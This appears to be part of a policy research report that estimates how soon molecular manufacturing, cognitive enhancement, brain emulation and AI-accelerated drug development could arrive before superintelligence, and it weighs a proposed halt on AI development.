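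An enzyme that speeds up one reaction is far from being a programmable factory. Self-assembly has no means of correcting errors, as the National Research Council's committee pointed out, so the chance of a serious defect grows with the number of parts. Smalley's point about water also applies, because proteins and DNA are poor tools for making silicon or steel. Drexler's answer in the 2003 debate was to use these molecules only at the beginning. Engineers would build simple machines that work in liquid, use them to gain some control over chemical reactions, and then build better machines from tougher materials.

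At a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) sketched a possible early stage in which self-assembled devices about 100 nanometres across, working in liquid and directed by outside signals, would add building blocks to a product. A gram would contain about 10¹⁵ devices, each making more than 1,000 movements a second. He suggested, with a question mark, that they might produce their own weight in a day, which would require each device to add the equivalent of about 600 carbon atoms a second. These are design targets, and the Munich arm meets only part of one, since it can move quickly but does not build anything.

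The biological route looks faster for AI-driven research because a laboratory can order thousands of designed proteins and test them together within weeks, while each microscope works on one spot at a time. The microscope route is closer to the hard materials that Drexler's factories would use. The two routes could be combined if proteins could be designed to hold and position the kinds of reactive tools that CBN makes, but that would need its own research programme.

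### Estimating the lead time

There is no well-founded estimate of how long a general-purpose molecular factory would take to develop. Nelson and Shipbaugh's RAND study from the 1990s, *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, judged the field too immature for a credible road map. Since then, the best guide to the pace of experiments is CBN's history. One of its scientists joined the company's predecessor in 2008 to take the idea beyond theory, according to his biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The company reported its first demonstrations in 2026, so the first few operations took about 18 years.

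At least five steps remain: a much longer list of reliable reactions, solid three-dimensional parts, moving machines built from those parts, machines that can place molecules themselves, and large numbers of such machines working together. Suppose each step would take eight years at today's pace, since researchers now have better tools than in 2008. The experiments would then take 40 years. The other figures in the table are also guesses, and they refer to the point when a general-purpose factory is in wide use.

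| Stage | Time needed today | Speed-up | Time needed in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20 years | 100 times | 0.2 years |
| Experiment | 40 years | 4 times | 10 years |
| Construction | 6 years | 2 times | 3 years |
| Approval | 1 year | none | 1 year |
| Spread | 4 years | 2 times | 2 years |
| Total | 71 years | 4.4 times | 16.2 years |

Experiments take up most of the time needed to develop molecular manufacturing, because each step depends on the one before. Researchers can't test a machine made of new parts until they have made the parts. AI could run many microscopes day and night and test many tools at once, but how much that helps depends on how often simulation can replace a physical test.

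The evidence from CBN is mixed. Blue and colleagues correctly expected that a stronger carbon bond in the tool would favour removing silicon. But with the original tool, the calculated strengths of the two bonds that could break differed by less than 1%, too little to predict which one would. AI may well provide more accurate simulations, which would help. Problems that appear only when thousands of parts work together would probably still need physical tests.

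If experiments go only twice as fast as today, the total rises to 26 years. If they go ten times as fast, it falls to about 10. The verdicts for the three planning lengths are therefore:

- *Short (under one year)*: A general-purpose factory will almost certainly not arrive. Better designs for tools and proteins will.
- *Medium (about five years)*: A factory in wide use is very unlikely. A government that wanted one for itself could skip approval and spread, but even with experiments 20 times as fast as today, the first working factory would take about 5.2 years. Narrower products, such as special electronic components with atoms in exact positions, could arrive much sooner.
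- *Long (twenty years or more)*: A factory is plausible, as long as the list of reliable reactions turns out to be long enough.

The illustrative weights earlier in this report assign a 23.5% chance to an interval of more than ten years. Some of those intervals would be shorter than 16 years, and the technology may never work as Drexler describes, so the chance of a widely used factory before superintelligence is probably well below 23.5%. A breakthrough in protein machines could raise that chance, mainly by letting researchers run the early experiments in parallel.

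### What it could be used for

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists computer chips, targeted medicines, devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air and machines that repair cells among the possible products of atom-by-atom manufacturing. If Drexler's calculations are right, it would also produce strong, light materials and very small computers. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring large-scale manufacturing of this kind forward by years or decades.

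The same factories could make weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention drones, nuclear arsenals and artificial pathogens, including mirror-image bacteria. Such bacteria could be made without this kind of factory and are a matter for biotechnology. The speed of production is a more general danger. A one-kilogram factory that doubled in size every day would reach a million tonnes in a month, given enough energy and raw materials. A country with a lead of a few weeks might then be able to outproduce everyone else. Drexler wrote in 2003 that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament", and governments that believed him would have a strong reason to race to develop it.

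Accidental self-replication gets more attention in fiction but is easier to avoid. A desktop factory that depends on purified chemicals, outside power and instructions from a computer can't spread in the wild. Bacteria copy themselves from ordinary materials, so someone might deliberately build a machine that does the same, but that would be much harder than building a factory that needs a steady supply of prepared parts.

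### How much to prepare now

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to arrive late in the technology explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. A late arrival fits their view that fields that depend on experiments will speed up less than others. By the time a molecular factory is close, far more capable AI should be available to help write the rules for it. Detailed regulations drafted today could also be useless, because nobody knows whether the first factory will work in liquid or in a vacuum, or what raw materials it will need.

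They still want some people to develop expertise, because nanotechnology could affect other problems. Cheaper and better chips, for example, could speed up AI itself, and fear of a rival's factory could undermine an arms-control agreement long before the factory existed. Nelson and Shipbaugh also argued that a careful feasibility study could keep a country from being surprised by foreign progress. This would cost little, since a few dozen chemists, engineers and arms-control specialists could follow the research and check ambitious claims, though training people to do this well takes years.

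An error rate below one in a million would be an important advance, and so would a molecular machine that placed molecules in long, programmable sequences without a person checking each one. A larger pattern of carbon atoms made by the same slow method would change little. The clearest warning would be a machine that made working parts for another machine like itself. After that, progress would depend less on the speed of human-built laboratories, and the 16-year estimate could soon be far too long.

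## Cognitive enhancement and brain emulation

Cognitive enhancement means raising people's mental abilities above the level they would otherwise reach. Brain emulation means reproducing a particular brain's working structure in software, closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would. Both matter in the period between transformative AI and superintelligence because people will have to make decisions about every other new technology, with much less time for each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a century of progress in a decade to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. More capable people might cope better, and some AI safety researchers want to create them before anyone builds superintelligence.

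Cognitive enhancement methods range from pills that work within an hour to genetic selection, which takes two decades because a child has to grow up. So far, the quick methods have small effects, and the ones that might have large effects are slow or unproven.

### Drugs, stimulation and implants

Stimulant drugs raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that brain cells use to signal each other, which makes it easier to stay alert and keep working. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a single dose. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.12, while d-amphetamine had no clear effect. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 0.21 would be about 3 points. But the tests measured abilities such as memory and attention, and the effect wears off within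 hours. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2023 that 40 volunteers put more effort into hard optimisation puzzles after taking such drugs, but the quality of that effort fell.

Electrical stimulation makes groups of neurons fire more readily or in step. Grover and colleagues applied a weak rhythmic current to the scalps of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day over four days. Their recall of word lists improved, and the improvement lasted at least a month. Larger effects have come from electrodes inside the brain. In epilepsy patients who already had such electrodes, Hampson and colleagues recorded the activity that accompanied successful remembering and played a similar pattern back, which raised memory scores by about a third. Neither result shows what stimulation would do for a healthy young scientist, whose memory probably has less room for improvement.

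A *brain-computer interface* records the activity of neurons through implanted electrodes, and software turns the signals into text, speech or cursor movements. In 2023, Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with a paralysing disease at 62 words a minute. This was a large improvement for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would communicate faster by speaking. The company Neuralink first put its implant into a person in January 2024. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

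More electrodes might not make people think better. Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits a second, far slower than the senses take in information. If that is right, thinking itself is the slow step, and a faster connection to a computer won't help much. An implant could get around the limit if outside hardware did some of the thinking, but nobody has shown how to do that. AI can improve the decoding software quickly, but each new implant still needs surgery and years of observing patients.

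### Editing the genes of adults

Gene editing in adults would change the DNA of existing brain cells. A modified virus or a fatty particle would carry an editing molecule into the cells to rewrite chosen letters of the genome. Doctors already treat some blood disorders by editing cells outside the body, and in 2025 an American team treated a baby's liver disease with an editor made for him.

Intelligence is a much harder target for gene editing in adults. It depends on thousands of genetic variants, most of which have tiny effects, so an editor would have to make hundreds of changes in billions of cells. The editor would also have to reach the brain, and most large particles can't pass into it from the blood. Many of the variants may act while the brain is forming, in which case changing them at the age of 40 would achieve little. Nobody has measured any effect of such editing on intelligence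 in people. Still, this is the only genetic method that would not require waiting for a child to grow up, so it would be useful to test whether such variants still matter in adult animals. That experiment would be cheap compared with developing the whole treatment.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Parents can already buy embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A *polygenic score* then adds up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. For IQ, the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

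average gain = k × 15 × c ÷ √2

Here, k is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The variable c is the correlation between the score and the trait. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. It assumed that inherited differences in IQ between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, according to a blog post about the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). The paper's simulation of ten million couples found a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The formula gives the same answer if the score explains half of the variation in IQ, roughly what perfect knowledge of the relevant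 genes would allow.

Real polygenic scores are much less accurate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men as imaginary parents and simulated ten or fifty embryos for each pair. Choosing the best of ten embryos raised predicted IQ by about 3 points, and choosing the best of five raised it by about 2.5.

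Scores have since improved because geneticists have more data and better statistical methods. The strongest published score is a commercial product. Among British siblings, it correlates at about 0.36 with results on a 13-question reasoning test. People often get different results when they retake such a short test, and correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.45. The developer won't publish its full method, so outsiders can't check the score.

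Estimates of how good scores can become also differ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the upper limit at 9 points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6 points, even with the best predictor that studies of this kind could produce. The table applies the formula to each case.

| Predictor | Variation in IQ explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
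|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, as in Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Upper limit in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Newest score, corrected for the short test | 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Upper limit in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 14% | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Newest score, uncorrected | 13% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Score tested by Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |

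The difference between 11.5 points and 3 comes almost entirely from the accuracy of the predictor. The correction for the short test also matters, because it raises the newest score above the lower of the two limits. This correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than the score on one test, but any error in the test's estimated reliability also makes the estimated gain wrong.

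Real families would gain less than the table suggests. *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the lab of a co-author of the 2019 study (Carmi Lab), lists the reasons. A typical IVF cycle produces five usable embryos, older mothers have fewer, and some embryos never lead to a birth. Scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for health give up some of the gain in IQ. Making more embryos helps little, since Karavani and colleagues found that choosing from 1,000 would give only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten.

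No couple can count on the average gain either. In an optimistic example with an average gain of about 6 points, the child's IQ would still have a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below 100. In Karavani and colleagues' study of height in 28 large families, the adult sibling with the top score was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

In 2026, selecting embryos for intelligence is legal in the United States and a few companies sell it, but it isn't part of ordinary fertility care. According to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinics. If selection raised the IQ of 1% of children by 7 points, the average IQ of their generation would rise by 0.07 points.

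### Editing embryos and repeating selection

Embryo selection is limited to the combinations of genes that the parents produce, whereas *embryo editing* would write in the desired variants. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, in which he had tried to change a single gene that affects resistance to HIV. Raising intelligence noticeably would require many edits, because each variant usually adds only a fraction of an IQ point. Every edit risks damaging other parts of the genome, and an embryo may end up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells.

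Nobody has measured an effect of embryo editing on intelligence. Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo selection, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company benefits if selection remains the main option, but such editing does face technical obstacles.

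*Iterated embryo selection* could have the largest effect of any genetic method. Researchers would choose the best embryos, turn cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. This fits several human generations into a few years of laboratory work. Shulman and Bostrom assumed the new eggs and sperm would mature in six months or less, so five rounds would take about two and a half years. With the newest score and ten embryos per round, five rounds would add at most 37 points. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and because the score was built from people with ordinary combinations of variants and might predict badly for combinations nobody has had.

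The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have made mouse eggs and sperm this way and produced healthy pups. By late 2025, human stem cells had yielded only immature forms of eggs and sperm. A team in Oregon tried another method that year, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and fertilising them. Most of the embryos soon stopped developing, and the rest had the wrong chromosomes. The repeated rounds also risk inbreeding, so the process would need many donors at the start. The children would then be less closely related to the parents who raise them, so fewer parents might want the procedure.

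### Adding twenty years

AI could improve the scores and perhaps solve the problem of lab-made eggs, but a child will still take about twenty years to grow up, so the method for estimating lead times treats childhood as a stage with no speed-up. Suppose parents start an IVF cycle on the first day of the interval and the child is born a year later. The table shows where each method would be when superintelligence arrives.

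| Method | Interval under one year | About five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and stimulation | Today's small gains | Somewhat better treatments | Possibly much better ones |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Trials in patients | Better devices for patients | Possible use by healthy people |
| Gene editing in adults | Laboratory work | Perhaps a first trial | Possible, if the variants still matter in adults |
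| Embryo selection | Unborn | Children aged about 4 | Young adults aged about 19 |
| Embryo editing | Laboratory work | Infants at most | Teenagers at most |
| Iterated selection | Laboratory work | Embryos at most | Children aged about 13 |

The last entry optimistically assumes that AI makes lab-grown eggs and sperm safe within three years. Under these assumptions, genetically enhanced children would become adults in time to help only at the very end of a twenty-year interval. Scientists and officials also need training after the age of 20, so the interval would have to last 25 to 30 years for enhanced people to do much in those roles.

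Starting embryo selection before transformative AI arrives helps only if transformative AI is a long way off. The first child born after polygenic screening was born in 2020 and will turn 20 in 2040, and that screening was for disease, not intelligence. In the short and medium cases, planners should treat embryo selection as a question of medical regulation and fairness, because it can't supply wiser decision-makers in time. AI advice could improve human judgement much sooner.

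### Scanning and tracing a brain

Brain emulation avoids the wait for someone to grow up because it copies an adult's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap treated it as an engineering project with four steps: scan a brain in fine detail, trace its wiring from the images, turn the wiring into a working model, and run the model on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is the most thorough account of progress since then.

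*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the processes that cause that behavior. An AI trained on somebody's diary could imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of that person would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

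To scan a brain today, researchers preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They then trace each neuron from slice to slice and mark the synapses, the junctions where neurons connect, to produce a wiring map called a connectome.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map in 2025 | Share of neurons recorded at once | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron |
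|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half | $30,000 |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | $10 million |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons | $14 million |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | $7 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples in patients | $8.6 trillion |

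The figure of $100 per neuron comes from recent zebrafish projects. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall by another factor of 8,600, which would take about 70 years at that rate. It may take longer, because human neurons are larger and more complicated than fish neurons.

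AI could shorten those 70 years considerably, because tracing is digital work. Tracing used to require a great deal of human checking, and in the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods cut the most important errors by a factor of ten or more, and that checking now costs about as much as taking the images. Another technique gives neurons molecular "barcodes" so software can match the broken pieces of a cell.

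Scanning will speed up less, since people have to build and run the microscopes. One promising alternative, *expansion microscopy*, swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show individual synapses. It also preserves labels on particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Dead tissue can be stored, so a well-funded project could buy thousands of microscopes and run them in parallel. Images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain more than 2,000 times as much. Compression by a factor of up to 128 would reduce the human total to around 20 exabytes.

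### Modelling it and running it

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but gives little information about how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change with experience. Researchers need recordings from living brains to learn this, and these are the largest gap. No team has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. The usual method tracks calcium changes inside cells, often at one to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to catch every signal. Most recordings last minutes or hours and require the animal's head to be held still. Researchers also rarely have a recording and a wiring map from the same animal.

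The shortage of data makes it hard to tell whether a model is right, because many different settings can reproduce the same recorded activity. Switching chosen neurons on or off narrows the possibilities, but it requires live experiments. Scientists also don't know which details a good model needs. It may have to include hormones, the supporting cells around neurons, and hundreds of chemical signals that nobody can yet track across a whole brain.

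The best results so far come from small animals. Models of the worm in a simulated body reproduce simple behaviours, and models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how certain neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But no existing model scores well on all the features that Zanichelli and colleagues consider relevant, such as learning, chemical signalling and a connection to a body. Even with a complete map of the fly's wiring, researchers are therefore still some way from emulating a fly.

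Whole-brain recording in mammals may never be practical, because light and electrodes can reach only a limited amount of living tissue. The proposed solution is to learn the rules that link structure to function in worms, fish and flies, and apply them to a scanned mammal brain, which will work only if the same rules hold in mammals. Human neurons can be studied in other animals to some extent. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes mice that grew human brain tissue in place of part of their own, which allowed researchers to record activity across the tissue. Much of the modelling is done in software, so AI could test millions of candidate models, but choosing between them would still require the missing measurements.

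Running a finished model looks like the easiest step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of today's leading AI chips can hold. If each human neuron needed the same amount, a human brain would take roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, a small fraction of those in a large data centre. It might take many more if the model has to include individual molecules, and the connections between chips could slow the model down.

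At today's pace, the first human emulation might take roughly 15 years of design, 30 years of experiments, 6 years of building microscopes and data centres, and a year to get permission. These figures are guesses. If AI makes design 100 times faster, experiments 4 times faster and building twice as fast, but doesn't speed up permission, the total falls from 52 years to about 12. If experiments go 10 times faster instead of 4, the total is about 7 years, and if they go only twice as fast, it is about 19. A human emulation is therefore out of reach in a short interval, unlikely in a medium one and plausible in a long one. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so AIs doing research could add far more thinking than the field has ever had.

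Once one emulation worked, its effects could spread much faster than those of a new generation of children, because its owner could copy it and, if the hardware allowed, run it faster than a living brain. Partial success brings a different risk. Researchers who understood some of the brain's methods could use them to build a new kind of AI before they could emulate anybody.

### Halting AI until people are smarter

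Some people want to enhance humans before building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that today's researchers can't make a superintelligence safe, and that a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more capable AI, and suggest that smarter humans might find a solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had already written in *New Paper* in 2013 that iterated embryo selection had "significant strategic relevance" for developing safe AI.

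Supporters argue that enhanced people would start with human feelings and values, whereas a new AI might not. They also think AI safety needs a few deep insights, which a large number of ordinary researchers may never have. Someone much more intelligent might recognise a fatal flaw in a plan before anybody acted on it.

Such a halt would likely have to last decades. With today's embryo selection, it would take a year to produce the children, perhaps 25 to raise and train them, and perhaps 10 for them to solve the problem, or about 36 years in total. Iterated selection would take about 48 years, because it would also require the rounds of selection and another 10 years or so to develop lab-made eggs and sperm and show that they are safe. Gene editing in adults might take 25 years, including the 10 years of research, but it may not work at all.

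The 36-year version would achieve very little. If 100,000 children of average parents each gained 7 points, about 565 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 otherwise. If IQ followed the same distribution everywhere, about 11 million people alive today would be above that level, and recruiting a few thousand of them to work on AI safety would be far quicker. Iterated selection would have a larger effect at the extreme. With a gain of 37 points, about 500 of the 100,000 children would have an IQ above 175, compared with about 2,400 people worldwide now. IQ scores mean little at that level, so nobody knows what such people could do.

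The proposal therefore makes sense only if AI safety needs abilities that almost nobody has and governments can keep a halt in place for several decades. Even the "extra year or two" that Dario Amodei has called for already looks difficult to achieve. Over 40 years, chips would improve, ideas would leak, and each new government would have to renew the commitment. A halt would also slow enhancement unless existing AI systems could continue doing biological research.

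The objection that delay postpones life-saving treatments is also much stronger against a 36-year halt, during which about 2.2 billion people would die at today's rate. Yudkowsky answers that those treatments are worth nothing if the same AI kills everyone, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely that is.

It is also uncertain whether smarter people would make AI safer. Some might use their abilities to build powerful AI sooner, or to gain power for themselves. A strict halt on AI development would reduce the first danger, but only until the halt ended or somebody broke it.

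Enhancement could still be worth some money as insurance. Clark describes a study by RAND, a research organisation, which lists a verifiable global halt as one of seven American strategies and recommends keeping several of them open. If a long halt happened, the world would be better off having already tested adult gene editing in animals and checked the safety of lab-made eggs. This research also has medical uses, so it would not be wasted if no halt came.

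### Objections to changing people

*Unequal access* is the most familiar objection. Rich parents can pay for IVF and genetic scores, and their children might have advantages that they pass on. The scores also work less well for some groups. In one American sample, the newest score for cognitive ability had 66% of its usual effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans, because geneticists built it mainly from Europeans' data. Public funding could help parents who can't afford selection, and larger studies of other populations would make the scores more accurate for them. At current gains, the difference between selected and unselected children is also small compared with existing differences between families, but leaving iterated selection to the market would be much harder to defend.

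Children can't consent to having their genes chosen, but no child consents to its genes or its upbringing in any case. Embryo selection also determines which child is born rather than changing a particular child's genes. Editing is harder to defend on these grounds because it changes a particular embryo and could injure the person it becomes. The consent problem is worst for brain emulation. Someone may agree to a scan before death, but the resulting copy could be duplicated, paused or made to work without having had any say. A reasonable minimum would be to settle what an owner may do to an emulation before anyone creates one.

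Safety objections depend on the method. For selection, the main medical risks are those of IVF, along with the chance that selecting for one trait also selects for an unwanted one. Carmi Lab warns that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. Tests of the newest score did not find more autistic traits in children with high scores, but the evidence is limited. *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the evidence on polygenic screening comes from models rather than from children. Parents may also get very little for their money. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reports that choosing among ten embryos usually reduces the risk of a disease only slightly. Live Science (2026) adds that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies can use it, and that little forces them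 to disclose their methods. Rules on accuracy and disclosure would be useful whatever happens with AI.

Iterated selection carries more serious risks because errors could build up in cells over several rounds and might not show until adulthood. Testing it properly would mean following children for decades, and neither AI nor a determined government could speed that up.

The most important long-term objection to enhancement is that it could *change what people want*. Genetic changes, unlike the effects of a drug, last a lifetime and pass to the next generation. Parents might select for obedience or ambition, and a government could encourage them to. Even selecting for intelligence alters personality slightly. Within families, children with a higher score for cognitive ability tend to grow up a little more emotionally stable. Few people would mind that change, but people altered to be content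 with their government might never want to undo it, so later generations could not be relied on to correct a mistake.

Schools, religions and advertising also shape what people want, and few people think they should all stop. The difference is that children can rebel against their education. Parents who choose separately and want different things for their children would also preserve much of the variety that makes mistakes correctable, so the danger is greatest when one authority chooses for everybody. Emulations could create the same danger in an afternoon, because an owner could adjust one copy until it never objected and then make a million copies of it. Keeping an unaltered original that the owner has no right to change would at least leave somebody able to notice the difference.

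Public opinion may limit all of this for a while. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites surveys in which only 13% to 28% of respondents approved of selecting embryos for intelligence. It compares this with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF birth in 1978. IVF later became ordinary medicine, so today's disapproval is weak evidence of what parents will do once they see healthy children born from selected embryos and worry that their own will fall behind.

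## Biotechnology and medicine

Most of biotechnology doesn't have the twenty-year wait of embryo selection, which can't produce better decision-makers until the children grow up. Biologists already do much of their design work on computers, order DNA by post and pay outside laboratories to run standard tests, so AI researchers could try out ideas without building anything first. New designs for drugs, vaccines and microbes will therefore probably appear early in the interval. Treatments will come later, because people still have to test each design on patients, manufacture it and deliver it.

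### One drug, from target to patient

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and design a molecule that blocks it. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months instead of the usual four or five years. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* puts the first human trial in 2022, about 30 months after the AI identified the target. Reaching that stage often takes three to six years.

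After that, progress was slower. A phase I trial tested the drug's safety in healthy volunteers. A phase II trial then enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than before, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, for 12 weeks. Insilico says it has now begun phase III, the large trial that regulators usually want before approval. If the remaining stages take the average time, patients could get rentosertib around 2031, about 12 years after the AI picked the target, compared with an average of about 15 years for other drugs.

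The trial lengths and success rates below are averages for all drugs, from an analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 by BIO, an American trade group.

| Stage | Usual time | Success rate | What AI had changed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target, design and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | – | 2.5 years for rentosertib |
| Phase I: is it safe? | 2.3 years | 52% | 80–90% succeed |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% | About 40% succeed, in very few trials |
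| Phase III: does it work in a large group? | 3.3 years | 58% | No track record yet |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% | No clear change |

Only about 8% of drugs that enter phase I trials reach the market, and for cancer drugs the figure is under 5%. Even if AI made the first stage of drug development instantaneous, the average drug would still need 10.5 years.

AI has improved drug molecules more than it has improved our understanding of disease. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-designed molecules had passed phase I trials, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that this advantage shrinks in phase II because phase I mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, while phase II tests whether attacking its biological target helps patients. Even the phase I result may overstate AI's advantage, because many of the drugs' developers chose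 well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely.

PitchBook's analysts are more optimistic. In BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, they compare a 40% phase II success rate for AI drugs with a current industry average of 29%. But they counted only ten completed trials, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. Some drugs have also clearly disappointed. DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed drugs, went no further than phase I, and Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported that its drug REC-994 had limited benefits.

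The best late-stage evidence comes from zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that its developers designed with AI. In phase III trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a separate comparison, described in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate with an existing pill. The figures come from the manufacturer, Takeda, but are based on large controlled trials. The existing pill targets the same protein, so here too AI helped design the molecule but didn't find its target. Even with AI design, about four years will separate Takeda's agreement to buy the drug in December 2022 from American regulators' decision, which they expect to make in early 2027.

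### The compressed century

Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for much faster progress in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to 150 years.

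Amodei argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. They are mostly general tools, such as gene editing, mRNA vaccines and better microscopes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a shortage of talent seems to limit them more than a shortage of laboratory time. The same few people often make several of them, and many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

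The CRISPR example is weak evidence for rapid progress. Its usefulness is easy to see in hindsight, but biologists in the 1980s knew of many other curiosities that led nowhere. A new tool also takes years to become a treatment. Researchers showed how to edit genes with CRISPR in 2012, and regulators first approved a therapy based on it in late 2023. Amodei's five to ten years also start with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is close to superintelligence, so much of the progress he predicts could come after superintelligence arrives.

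### How fast a trial can go

Amodei argues that clinical trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work. It takes a huge study to show that a cancer drug adds a few months of life. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in about nine months because they worked very well, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects trials of better drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

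In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that this argument confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens older people's bones. Drug tests in rats predict the human response unusually well, and 84% of phase III trials for the disease succeed. But fractures are rare, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

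Amodei is right that trials of powerful drugs can be much smaller or shorter, but such trials can also miss side effects. Suppose that 5% of patients on the existing treatment break a bone within three years. To have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit of a new drug that prevents a fifth of these fractures, a company would need to follow about 18,000 people for three years. If the drug prevents four-fifths of them, about 750 people would be enough. Alternatively, the company could recruit about 14,000 people and finish in two months, provided that the drug works immediately. But only half of the 750 people would take the new drug, so a side effect that harms one patient in 500 would have about an even chance of going unnoticed. A two-month trial of any size would not detect harm that takes five years to appear.

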